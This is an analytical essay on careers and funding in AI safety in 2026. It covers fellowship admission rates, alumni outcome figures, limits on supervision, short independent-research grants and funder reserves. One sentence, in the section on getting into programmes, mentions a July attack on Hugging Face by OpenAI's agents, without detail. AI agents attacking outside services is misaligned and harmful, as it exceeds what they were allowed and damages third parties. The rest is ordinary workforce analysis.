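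His figures also allow a rough estimate of job openings. A field of 1,100 people growing by 17% to 40% a year, the range estimated from his lists, adds about 190 to 440 posts annually. If we assume that 10% of staff leave each year, employers need another 110 people to replace them. The total is about 300 to 550 openings a year, with roughly four to eight fellows for each.

The true ratio is probably lower. Many people attend two or three programmes and appear in the total each time, and some fellows already have jobs. The field is also larger than McAleese's list and may have grown unusually fast in 2026. But even a field twice as large would have openings for only about a quarter to a half of the fellows.

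### Getting into a programme

MATS, a mentored research programme, moved to three rounds a year in 2026. For its summer round, it used a language model to screen out applicants who clearly fell short and to grade the rest (MATS, 2026). On the main research track, about 600 people went on to apply to specific mentors, who ranked them.

ARENA (2026) teaches machine-learning skills for safety work in an intensive London course of four or five weeks. SPAR, a remote programme of the nonprofit Kairos, matches part-time volunteers with mentors for three months. BlueDot Impact works with people at an earlier stage. Before setting it up, its founders ran an introductory alignment course that cost £440 per student, and they turned away only a quarter of applicants.

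| Programme | Applications | Places | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | about 2,200 | about 120 offers | 5% |
| ARENA, May to June 2026 | 571 | 27 started | 5% |
| SPAR, latest 2026 round | 6,000 | over 500 expected | at least 8% |
| The BlueDot founders' early course | 450 | 342 offers | 76% |

An applicant's chance of getting into at least one programme is higher than a single programme's admission rate suggests, because people apply to several. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five programmes, which have 50 places each. Every programme admits 5%, but if nobody takes two places, a quarter of the applicants get in somewhere. MATS also says it regularly accepts people who have applied several times before.

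Applications rose quickly in 2026. ARENA's previous three rounds had drawn about 330, 280 and 370 applications, according to its earlier report. SPAR's total rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Kairos (2026) found that many of the additional applications were weak, though the number of strong ones also rose. Many applicants mentioned Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Public alarm about AI can evidently bring people into the field even when pay doesn't change.

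Pay varies widely. SPAR described its mentees in 2025 as volunteers who gave 5 to 20 hours a week. LASR Labs, where teams of three or four write a research paper together, offered £11,000 for 13 weeks in summer 2026. MATS paid $15,000 for 12 weeks that summer and raised this to $19,200 for winter 2027, with free housing and meals. Anthropic pays the most. Its fellows get $3,850 a week for four months, about $65,000 in all, plus roughly $15,000 a month for computing, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*.

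### What the alumni figures count

The programmes report very different results, partly because they count different things.

| Programme | Reported result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs, 2026 | 90% | Alumni who have "gone on to work" in AI safety or security |
| MATS, survey in 2024 | 78% | Respondents working or interning on alignment, or researching it independently |
| MATS, November 2026 | 75% | Alumni from before 2026 now working in alignment, transparency or security |
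| Anthropic Fellows | over 35% | Past fellows who joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety |
| ARENA, June 2026 | 6 of 26 | Participants with a full-time safety job starting within four months |
| Kairos, 2026 | about 80 people | Alumni in full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations |

LASR's wording would include someone who worked in the field for a year and then left, whereas MATS's latest figure covers people working in it now. The 2024 figure includes interns and independent researchers, some of whom may have had only a few months' income ahead of them. MATS also says that over 80% of its fellows get a 6 to 12 month extension at $7,680 a month. Fellows on an extension are working in AI safety but have yet to find an employer.

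Anthropic's figure covers only people it hired itself, so a fellow who took a safety job elsewhere does not count. An earlier Anthropic job description instead counted full-time offers, whether or not fellows accepted them, and put the share at over 40%. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the offer rate at 25% to 50%, depending on the cohort. The first cohort was to have only 10 to 15 people. According to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), the fellowship now has tracks in machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning, so a future count of fellows who join Anthropic may include people who don't work on safety.

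*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) found that 78% of respondents worked on alignment. It had 72 respondents, 46% of the alumni at the time, and people who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey about it. The share among all alumni was probably somewhere between 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, and 90%, if all of them did. Narrowing that range would require information about the people who did not reply.

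MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025 and received 123 replies, but the percentages it reported are weak evidence of where alumni work. Its analysts warn that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer. They also report the share at AI safety organisations inconsistently, as 50% to 80% or more in their summary and 83% to 100% in their table. For the latest cohort, the table lists 94% of respondents at safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, so the categories must overlap.

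Kairos avoided missing replies by using an AI agent to search for its alumni online and checking each result by hand. It used a strict definition of an AI safety organisation and calls its total of about 80 conservative. But that total covers several years and all of Kairos's programmes, and SPAR alone had 309 mentees in autumn 2025, according to Kairos. Most participants in such a large part-time programme probably do not go straight into a job in the field.

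Even an accurate count of participants with jobs would not show how many people a programme had helped. ARENA's six participants with jobs had all received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes when it ended, two of them as a direct result of attending. Eight of the 26 who finished the course had come from AI safety work or another fellowship. By contrast, only 18 of the 342 people on the BlueDot founders' early course worked in AI safety when they were accepted, which gave its organisers a baseline to subtract from any later total.

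A programme that admits one applicant in twenty will pick people whom employers might have hired anyway. MATS could test this by comparing its fellows with waitlisted applicants whom mentors had ranked just below them. Even if more of the fellows were hired, they might not have become better researchers, because a fellowship can also help people get hired by strengthening their CVs. If the number of posts is fixed, a stronger CV only changes who gets them. In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni said MATS had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that it had provided a mentor's reference.

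### Hundreds of applicants and empty posts

Employers seldom publish how many people apply for each job. One anonymous organisation reported 670 applications for a single post running special projects, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a study based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven employers and recruiters. Reading 670 applications would take 56 hours at five minutes each. One interviewee described spending 30 seconds on each CV, which would take less than six hours in total.

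Some posts still stayed empty for months. One senior candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including eight hours of tests and a work trial. Other candidates met interviewers who had not read their earlier answers or who knew little about the work. These accounts come from professionals interviewed about hiring, most of whom had come forward after their interviewers' first article on hiring problems, so they may have had worse experiences than the average applicant.

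The employers disagreed about the quality of applicants. One regularly found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance. Others received CVs that matched the job description suspiciously well, from people who could not discuss the experience they listed. At one organisation, candidates with impressive operations backgrounds did badly in trials, and someone with a less obvious background did much better. An employer can therefore have hundreds of applicants without knowing which can do the job.

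Several employers also preferred an empty post to a bad hire. A bad hire takes up a manager's time and can harm a small team, while the work left undone when a post is empty is easy to overlook. A reader with experience in financial and professional services replied that employers there generally see an empty post as the bigger risk. AI safety organisations might reasonably be more careful, but an eight-month search seems hard to reconcile with the field's common belief that very little time remains.

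In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical jobs. They described the same shortage of supervisors that 80,000 Hours had described in 2018, even at organisations that had money for salaries. Employers therefore looked for people who needed almost no supervision and relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trusted. Some thought a three-month fellowship was too short to show whether someone could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

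Interviewees found "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions and decide what to drop, the hardest skill to teach. AI companies wanted people who could work in a large shared codebase, which outsiders seldom get to practise. When the companies needed people to put safety methods into products, they often used engineers they already employed. For policy jobs, interviewees wanted direct experience of government, and found that many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed or how officials made decisions. Some of the larger organisations had supervisors to spare but could not hire because of internal headcount limits.

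An organisation's hiring needs also depend on its size. In an earlier set of interviews, MATS found that groups with fewer than 10 staff mainly wanted people to run experiments. Those with 10 to 30 wanted managers and coordinators more, presumably because the founders could no longer supervise everyone. MATS calls these managers and coordinators "amplifiers". Its co-director Ryan Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that training more of them was the easiest improvement the field could still make.

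The EA Forum reviewer also found many juniors and few people able to mentor or manage them, but relied heavily on MATS's own publications, so the two accounts are not independent. Senior operations staff were especially scarce because employers wanted both long experience and commitment to the field, and mostly found candidates with only one. Few programmes taught security skills, though nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required them.

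Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field now needed generalists who can run programmes and organisations more than it needed researchers. MATS and Kairos both train people for the gaps they describe, so each benefits if others accept its diagnosis. But both shortages can exist at once. A good head of operations gives a research director more time to supervise, which may be the quickest way to make room for another researcher.

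### The absorption limit

If a senior researcher can supervise three juniors, an organisation with 10 seniors can employ 30 juniors. If a donor offers to pay for 60 more, the organisation cannot use the money until it has another 20 seniors. The ratio is only illustrative, but LASR's supervisors have teams of three or four, and SPAR had about four mentees per project in autumn 2025.

If it cannot recruit seniors from outside, it has to wait for its own juniors to develop. Suppose 10% of juniors become senior each year and 10% of seniors leave. The organisation starts with 10 seniors, gains three and loses one, which leaves 12, who can supervise 36 juniors. Its full size has grown from 40 people to 48, or by 20%. In general:

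- Growth a year = juniors per senior × share of juniors who become senior − share of seniors who leave

| Assumptions | Growth a year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20% | 3.8 |
| Each senior supervises five juniors | 40% | 2.1 |
| 20% of juniors become senior each year | 50% | 1.7 |
| 20% of seniors leave each year | 10% | 7.3 |

Spending more on junior salaries does not raise these growth rates, but spending on senior researchers and research managers can. Higher pay may keep senior researchers from leaving or attract them from universities and industry, although an organisation that recruits from another safety group only moves the shortage there. Funders can also pay for research managers, who follow several projects and help junior researchers with planning and everyday problems. MATS considers these managers essential to the field's growth. The EA Forum reviewer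 thought that a good research manager did not have to be an outstanding researcher, which would widen the choice of candidates.

Nobody has measured how quickly juniors become capable of leading others. In early 2023, one participant in an online discussion guessed that the best juniors would be ready after a year or two of doing their own research. Kairos now believes its most promising participants start useful work within 5 to 9 months, instead of the 1 to 3 years it had expected. But it bases this on a small group it had already selected, and someone who does useful work after nine months may still need years before supervising anyone.

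Training programmes also need senior researchers' time. MATS has about 100 mentors for some 120 fellows in each cohort, and many of those mentors work for the organisations that want to hire. Mentoring a fellow usually leaves them less time for junior staff, though it may help the fellow become a senior researcher. Kairos plans to reduce the burden by hiring research managers to support SPAR's less experienced mentors.

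AI tools could ease or tighten the limit. MATS's interviewees said experienced engineers got more out of AI coding agents because they noticed bad designs, whereas juniors often accepted poor code that later had to be rewritten. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Having fewer juniors would reduce the demand for supervision but also leave fewer people to become senior. With two juniors per senior instead of three, growth in the example falls from 20% to 10%. Smaller teams with better tools might still get more done. The interviewer told a reader that he had not formally checked how well MATS's 2024 forecasts had held up.

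### Founding more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, argued in September 2023 that the field should found more organisations. Many capable people were not getting jobs, and he did not think existing employers could grow fast enough to hire them. A new organisation can try a research direction that no existing employer wants to pursue, without the staff limits that hold back some larger organisations.

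Hobbhahn took part in MATS before he co-founded Apollo, which he says "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an organisation. MATS had had 446 fellows by early 2026, so that is around 45 people, though several may have co-founded the same organisation.

However, founding an organisation doesn't create senior researchers. If a founder leaves a team of three juniors to start a new team of three, the field has no more room for juniors than before. It may have less, since the founder now has to spend time raising money, finding an office and hiring staff. The field gains places if the founder wasn't supervising anyone before, or if running an organisation brings out an ability to lead that an employer would have been slow to use. A researcher at FAR.AI made a similar objection in early 2023, saying that there were too few organisations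 because there were too few senior people to start them.

Another participant in that discussion thought existing organisations were the best place to train founders, since former staff of older ones had started Anthropic and Redwood Research. By this reasoning, a field with few founders should first place its best juniors in good teams, then help them leave later to start their own organisations. But the field gives them little reason to become founders. The EA Forum reviewer noted that founders get little more status than successful researchers and carry much more risk.

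It is uncertain whether founders are scarcer than researchers. The reviewer suspected a shortage of leaders but found no solid evidence, partly because a leadership vacancy is hidden when a researcher reluctantly fills it. As far as the reviewer could tell, incubators, which help people set up organisations, had not published figures showing a lack of good applicants. The reviewer guessed that people founded a few tens of AI safety organisations each year, but that perhaps only a few were having an impact.

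Hobbhahn's remedy seems most useful when a senior person is free, or when an employer with spare supervisors has stopped hiring. It is much less promising for a group of recent fellows without a leader. A shared office and finance team could help a new group by leaving its founder more time to supervise. Kairos plans to open an incubator in early 2027 that offers this kind of practical help. It plans to focus on non-technical projects, which it thinks existing incubators serve poorly.

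### Short grants and late hiring

An organisation can have people ready to supervise new staff and still delay hiring because its grant will soon run out. For example, a hypothetical organisation has 10 staff and enough money to pay them for 18 months. Hiring takes four months, and the organisation wants enough money to pay new staff for at least a year after they start. By then, it could pay its original 10 staff for another 14 months, or 140 person-months. That would pay 11 staff for almost 13 months but 12 for less than a year, so the organisation can hire only one person.

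If the same organisation had money for 36 months instead of 18, it could hire 16 people under the same rule. That is far more than twice as many as it could hire with the smaller grant, most of which goes to current salaries. But if only three of its staff were senior and each could supervise three juniors, it would have room for just two more juniors, and hiring would be limited by a shortage of supervisors rather than money.

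Slow hiring makes a short grant worse. If the organisation took eight months to fill a post, it would have only 10 months' money left for its existing staff, so it could not offer a permanent job until the funder renewed the grant. It could offer a contract that ended with the grant, but experienced people with permanent jobs would be the most likely to refuse. If it waited for the renewal, the best candidate might take another job.

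No survey seems to have measured how often this happens. Even a well-known programme such as MATS can depend on the next donation. In its report on the 2025 interviews, MATS thanked Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, whose money it needed to run its upcoming programmes and keep some of its staff.

A large grant in 2026 let Kairos hire well ahead of its needs. In January it had three staff and focused on programmes with a low cost per participant. It then raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, grew to 12 staff and planned to reach 18 by the end of the year. It was recruiting for 10 posts at once, including several programme heads. Kairos says the new strategy behind this growth also came from a changed view of what the field lacked.

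Kairos will probably spend most of the $50 million on things other than its own staff's salaries. Its highest advertised base salary is $270,000, and 18 people at that rate would cost $4.9 million a year, less than a fifth of the $25 million available. Much of the rest can pay for workshops, student groups and larger training rounds, which will send more people to employers that lack supervisors. One reader warned Kairos about growing too quickly and starting so many projects at once, and advised it to be ready to dismiss some of the people it hired.

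## How unstable funding shapes individual careers

Independent researchers have funding for shorter periods than most of the organisations that might hire them. Bergal and colleagues list the LTFF's public grants from January 2022 to April 2023, most with a one-line description. Twenty-five of these grants gave one person a stipend for six months of research or study connected with AI. The stipends ranged from $4,524 to $70,000, with a median of $30,000, and 15 were between $20,000 and $50,000. More than 20 other grants lasted two to four months.

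About 15 stipends lasted a year, with a median of $96,000, so people with year-long grants also tended to have more money each month. Several of them were researchers the fund already knew well, such as John Wentworth ($180,000) and Alexander Turner ($220,000).

### A year that starts with a six-month grant

Suppose a researcher has a grant from 1 January to 30 June and wants another. Wentworth (2021) says in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that each application took him about a day and that a decision usually came in about a month. The LTFF's later median was also about a month, but Bergal gives a mean of 54 days, which was raised by some very long waits. To allow 54 days, the researcher has to apply by 7 May, after 18 weeks of work. A finished project would make a stronger application, but a researcher who waits until 30 June to apply will hear back in late July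 at the median speed, or on 23 August at the mean.

A second grant is far from certain. One of the fund's managers once said that most grants to individuals were for a career change or a single project, and that renewals were usually held to a higher standard. The researcher should therefore also apply for jobs. The rejected applicant from 2019 spent seven or eight weeks on 20 applications, or about two days on each. At that rate, five applications would take two weeks. If writing up results takes another week, 23 of the 26 weeks remain for research.

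The table shows three versions of the year. In the third, the researcher is also turned down for jobs and doesn't find work until November.

| | Renewed on time | Renewed late | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application sent | 7 May | 30 June | 7 May |
| Reply | 5 June | 23 August | 30 June |
| Next income starts | 1 July | 23 August | 1 November |
| Weeks without income | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Weeks of paid research in the year | 46 | 42 | 32 |

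The rejected researcher has to make $30,000 last ten months, or $3,000 a month before tax. That means saving $12,000 of the grant between January and June without knowing whether they will need it. Even the researcher with the late renewal needs almost two months' savings, and more if the payment is slow. Bergal and colleagues mention several grants that the fund had approved but not yet paid.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is closing, so applicants in 2026 face a different set of funders. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that its managers wanted to do other work, and that some of the grants they most wanted to make, including grants to individuals, were legally complex and took a disproportionate amount of time. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and other projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. If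 Lightcone Commons takes two months to decide every quarterly round, as it was due to for the first, someone who just misses a round could wait five months for an answer. A researcher on a six-month grant would then have to apply for the next one in the first month to be safe.

EA Funds has also started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has full-time staff and accepts applications at any time. It aims to reply quickly but has not promised a response time. Its initial budget of about $1 million would pay for roughly 33 six-month stipends at the old median, but the fund also plans to support new organisations and is trying to raise much more. It warns that applicants who cannot get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead.

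### What a stipend has to pay for

The LTFF commonly offered people about 70% of what it thought they would earn in industry, without health insurance, an office or administrative help. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, thought self-employed people needed 20% to 40% more than employees to cover insurance, payroll taxes and paperwork. By his estimate, a grant of 70% of an industry salary, with nothing added for these expenses, was worth about as much as a job paying 50% to 58% of that salary.

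In the post *Grantees how do you structure your finances and career*, someone considering a grant asks how tax, healthcare and retirement savings work without an employer, and whether people expect to live on grants for their whole careers. These questions matter to someone in mid-career who wants to raise a family, though they might not trouble a recent graduate. A reader answered that a grantee is essentially a freelancer. People who are young or have savings can therefore bear the risk most easily, but they may not be the best researchers.

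The following rates come from employers, programmes and funders already mentioned. Most are from 2026, but the first and last are from 2022 or 2023.

| Position | Pay per month | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the strongest researchers, at an AI company (LTFF estimate, 2023) | over $33,000 | No end date |
| Kairos, highest advertised base salary | $22,500 | No stated end date, but the employer has a two-year grant |
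| Anthropic Fellow | $16,700 | 4 months |
| MATS fellow on an extension | $7,680 | 6 to 12 months |
| MATS fellow, winter 2027 | $6,900, with housing and meals | 12 weeks |
| LTFF six-month stipend, median | $5,000 | 6 months |

Alignment researchers with only a few months' funding are mostly also the worst paid, rather than being paid more to make up for the risk. Anthropic's fellowship is an exception, paying more than three times the median LTFF stipend. The real difference is smaller, because the LTFF figure is several years old and includes students and people in cheaper cities. Universities probably pay less than companies, but they fund doctoral students for years.

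### Researchers who stayed and researchers who left

Wentworth did well on his own. He quit a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things for about a year and got his first grant in late 2019. Two years later he was setting his own research agenda and expected to make about $90,000 that year. The LTFF's grant reports for *May 2021* (2021) and *December 2021* (2021) list $35,000 and $50,000 for his work, with the $50,000 coming from a private donor. He thought someone with his background who knew what they wanted from the start could have got a grant within a few months. He advised people to begin by writing about alignment in public, as he had before he left his job.

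Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes a four-year attempt to work in alignment that ended differently. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano helped him get nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. Two funds, including the LTFF, then rejected him, and he knew of no organisation that would hire him to work remotely. He had settled on $5,000 a month, the same as the later median stipend. From that he had to pay his own social insurance and save for periods without a grant, and he took time off to do his accounts. Möhn says people treated him well, and he does not urge others to leave. He gave up while funders were complaining about a lack of good applicants, so more money in the field might not have kept him.

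Even a salaried researcher can end up in the same position. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* is by a member of MIRI's agent foundations team, which worked on the theory of goal-directed systems until MIRI closed it in a change of strategy. The author had lost much of the first half of the year to the decision about the team, then to grant and job applications. After a little over a month without a job, the author mostly stopped looking for money, went back to research and asked readers for monthly donations.

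Independent researchers also have no manager to notice when a project is going wrong. Thomas Larsen, who assessed Joseph Bloom's application to the LTFF, encouraged Bloom to apply to safety organisations because he thought people generally got more done there than alone. But those jobs were so competitive that Bloom probably wouldn't get one, so Larsen was happy to fund him for six months. Bloom later received more money, and Anthropic mentioned his work in one of its research updates.

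### Do short grants lead to quick projects?

The argument that short grants push researchers toward safer projects is an inference from incentives, and nobody seems to have tested it. A researcher who has to reapply after 18 weeks needs something to show by then. Wentworth describes three ways to convince the Long-Term Future Fund: an unusually clear application, a reference from somebody the managers trust, or public writing that shows an understanding of the problem. Newcomers will usually have to rely on public writing. A project that produces a clear blog post within 18 weeks is therefore safer than one that may produce nothing for two years.

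The LTFF's list is some evidence against this. At least six of the 25 six-month stipends paid for theoretical work, which is often hard for outsiders to judge. The fund also agreed to pay half of Vanessa Kosoy's stipend for two years of highly mathematical alignment research, with MIRI paying the other half. Habryka had engaged little with the research and relied largely on other people's opinions of her. However, the list leaves out projects that people decided not to propose, and Kosoy had a track record and references that a beginner would lack.

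People may also choose quick projects because they expect AI to take off soon. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects this within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. That person would choose a short project even with ten years of funding. Grants probably matter more for people who expect AI to take longer and want to work on something difficult.

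### Do researchers follow their funders' preferences?

There is a little testimony about how funding affects individual careers. A critic of Open Philanthropy wrote in an online discussion that promising people who wanted to do theory were instead doing work they expected not to matter, because that was where the jobs were. The critic had met two people who had more or less burned out as a result. This is weak evidence about the whole field, since it comes from two cases reported by someone who wanted more money for theory.

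Organisations can sometimes get round a funder's preferences by asking for money for the project the funder likes best, then spending what they save on something the funder likes less. A researcher with only one project can't do this. When Caleb Parikh assessed an LTFF grant to Conjecture, an alignment start-up, for a workshop in Japan, he thought the possibility that Conjecture would shift money in this way, together with his concerns about its leadership, made the grant about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been.

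Some funders support work they disagree with. Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of Alexander Turner's research and had not been excited about it for most of Turner's career. He still thought the fund's grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years, and he especially wanted to reward work that showed he had been at least partly wrong. Turner had received $30,000 in both 2020 and 2021 and $31,500 in 2022 before the year-long grant of $220,000, so Habryka had several years of results to judge. Newcomers with unpopular ideas have a harder case to make because they lack that record.

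Following a funder's judgement can be reasonable, since an experienced grantmaker may know better than a beginner which ideas have already failed. A salaried job can limit a researcher's choices too, because most employers have their own agendas.

### Moving to AI companies

The evidence that insecure funding pushes people into companies is also mostly testimony. The Long-Term Future Fund (2024) had funded independent researchers to work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding the concepts a model uses, and believed that Anthropic had hired some of them. Parikh expected smaller grants to push some people towards better-paid industry jobs. Nobody seems to have counted such moves, and even a count would not show how many people would have stayed if their grants had been longer.

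Besides a salary, a company offers researchers experienced colleagues, computing power and access to models that outsiders may not be able to study. If the researchers Anthropic hired continued the same work, as the LTFF believed they would, alignment may have gained from the move. But they lose some freedom to choose their questions and to speak in public. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) criticised Anthropic, OpenAI and Google over "dubious firings" and new clauses that restrict what staff can say.

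### Leaving large companies

Some people left in 2026 over the work itself or to speak more freely. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned of the dangers of increasingly powerful AI. Robert O'Callahan later left Google because his team was developing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that published interviews about the risk of extinction come mostly from former employees, since companies discourage current staff from talking about it. The same pressure exists outside companies. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse left a communications job at the UK AI Security Institute after a year to speak her mind, according to Shapira (2026), in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*

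These departures are weak evidence about funding, and neither O'Callahan nor Hastings-Woodhouse was leaving an alignment research job. Quitting on principle can also be expensive. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he was prepared to give up millions of dollars in shares rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

Geoffrey Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he left DeepMind for the UK's AISI in December 2023, then decided to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and start a nonprofit. The nonprofit, Resolution, had almost 30 staff within a couple of months, partly because it merged with Timaeus, another research group, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Few people can do what Irving did, but each large new nonprofit gives other researchers a place to work with a salary and colleagues.

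Investors fund another group of employers. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites The Economist's count of 29 new private laboratories, founded over two years, which have raised $23 billion between them. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised $8 billion, about eight times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. But it also aims to make AI more capable, so only part of this money will go to alignment. Fewer than 35% of the 29 had released a commercial product. The rest presumably depend on their next round of investment, as a nonprofit depends on its next grant.

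### Advice to newcomers in late 2026

In 2021 Wentworth told postgraduates and adjunct professors that if they could do good technical alignment research, they could probably increase their income by doing it independently. Career advice like this can go out of date before people can act on it. Anyone slow to follow Wentworth's would have been seeking grants during the shortage of 2023.

80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) said that not everyone who wanted to do as much good as possible should work on AI. On 30 November 2026, the organisation's podcast host, Luisa Rodriguez, was much more insistent. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, she asked people who thought they could work on AI safety, including those already working on other important problems, to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She thought humanity might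 have only a year left to affect the outcome, and said that many safety organisations could not find the right people.

She borrows an argument for hurrying from Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, which is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders. If there is one year left, someone who needs three months to change jobs has nine useful months, so a month's delay loses a ninth of them, or 11%. If there are five years left, the same delay loses less than 2%. The calculation assumes that the person finds a job within three months, which many applicants do not.

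Rodriguez warns that applicants may hear nothing back, that many people drop out when they see how much work is involved, and that the effort might not work out. She advises taking an online course, publishing some writing and building side projects. One of her colleagues got his job after building a website that matched people with AI safety roles. People can do all of this without resigning, and those who keep a job while applying risk mostly time. The financial risk starts when someone gives up a salary to study full-time, or leaves a permanent post for a three-month fellowship.

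She also tells people that they can return to their old work if the world gets through this period. Some will be able to, but 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* warns that people at the start of an academic career will probably weaken their chances of an academic job if they switch. A tenured professor can move into AI safety research without giving up the post, but a postdoc who leaves for a year may be unable to return. 80,000 Hours suggests that newcomers look for the AI safety version of the work they already do, such as operations, journalism or government. Those skills would still be useful elsewhere if the job ended with the grant.

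## Plans for matching people and money

Funders can do more than individual researchers to make careers steadier, because they decide how long grants last, how much money to keep in reserve and how many people to train.

### Longer grants and exit grants

A longer grant is the simplest way to make a research job more secure, but it ties up the funder's future budget. Suppose a funder spends $100 million a year on three-year grants, paid in yearly instalments. After the first few years, about $67 million of each year's budget goes to grants it has already made, which leaves $33 million for renewals and newcomers. If the budget then falls by a third, the funder can keep its promises only by making no new grants that year.

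The funder could instead set aside the full cost of each grant at the start. A fall of a third would then reduce new grants by a third, but the funder would have to keep about $100 million in the bank. Either way, it would be stuck for longer with grants that turned out badly. Coefficient Giving limited this risk in its grant to Resolution by making about a third of the money depend on hiring and computing needs, but an employer can't safely promise jobs with money it may never get.

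An exit grant gives a grantee a few more months of funding after a funder decides to stop supporting them. In a comment on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a FAR.AI reader credited Open Philanthropy with making such grants to organisations. Independent researchers might need them more. A hundred six-month stipends at the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) old median of $30,000 would cost $3 million. If the funder didn't renew 60 of them, paying each of those researchers for two extra months would cost another $600,000, enough for 20 more stipends.

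Exit grants are an expensive way to support work the funder no longer wants, when the money could go to new applicants. The case for them is strongest for people who gave up a job to take the original grant, since two months' pay could keep them from having to accept the first job they find. Exit grants also depend on the funder still having money, and the FTX Future Fund, whose grantees needed them most, could not pay.

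### Reserves

A fund with savings can keep making grants when donations fall. In July 2023 the LTFF had enough saved for one month of spending. If it had saved $12 million, a year's spending at the time, it could have covered that autumn's shortfall of $450,000 a month for more than two years.

But $12 million would also have paid for 400 six-month stipends, so building such a reserve during a shortage would have made the shortage worse. It would have been better to build one in 2021 or early 2022, when funders had trouble finding enough good projects. One reader of *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* suggested that individual donors who earn to give could do the same, investing their money when funding is plentiful and donating it when funding is scarce. They would need to know whether funding was scarce, which even full-time researchers had trouble finding out in 2023.

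Manifund (2025) complains that funders base grants on what a project costs, regardless of its value. This makes it harder for grantees to save, because an organisation that does valuable work cheaply ends the year with no extra money. Funders could let grantees keep a surplus, although some grantees would then ask for more than they needed.

Organisations could also earn more on the money they already hold. The FAR.AI reader admitted that his own organisation could do better at this, and pointed out that government money market funds paid about 5% in 2023, while some organisations kept their cash in accounts that paid nothing. On $10 million, that 5% comes to $500,000 a year, enough to pay three researchers $150,000 each. Interest rates change, but moving the cash costs almost nothing.

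### More funders and more grantmakers

Suppose one donor supplies 80% of an organisation's budget and has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. If four donors each supplied 20% instead, and each had the same 10% chance of leaving independently of the others, the chance of losing them all in the same year would be 1 in 10,000. The organisation would lose at least one donor in about a third of years, but it could usually survive the loss.

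The organisation would also have to apply and report to four donors instead of one. Manifund mentions "funder chicken", which presumably means each donor waits for another to pay first. Lightcone Commons tries to reduce both problems by letting donors share assessors and split the cost of a project. Its donors commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time, so it may attract new donors without making their funding steadier. For smaller projects, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* describes grantmaking.ai, where anyone can publish an assessment of a project and donors can coordinate. Its first round offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000.

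The more serious objection is that the donors may not be independent. Jaan Tallinn has different priorities from Coefficient Giving, but he is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, according to *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026). A fall in Anthropic's share price could therefore reduce his giving and that of the company's founders and staff at the same time.

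Hiring more grantmakers is cheap relative to the money they handle. A grantmaker who cost $300,000 a year and directed $30 million would cost 1% of the money granted. The larger drawback is that a good grantmaker for technical research could often lead research instead. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that there are 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide, and still wants many more.

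Favaloro reports that Open Philanthropy's technical team looked for projects it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent ones ready for funding. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) describes assessing applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He struggled to find worthy ones in 2021, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support, and he didn't have time to investigate all the promising ones properly. His rounds covered many kinds of organisation, whereas Favaloro was writing only about technical research. More grantmakers would probably help soonest where applications are already waiting. In technical research, they would also have to find people to start projects, which takes longer.

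### Senior people and founders

Coefficient Giving is now trying to find founders directly to take on important safety problems that nobody is responsible for. Its *Project Tailwind* offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

A new organisation with the full $20 million could employ 44 people for three years at $150,000 each a year. If each senior researcher can supervise three juniors, it would need 11 seniors, including the founder. Without a plan for finding the other ten, funding founders only moves the shortage of supervisors to new organisations.

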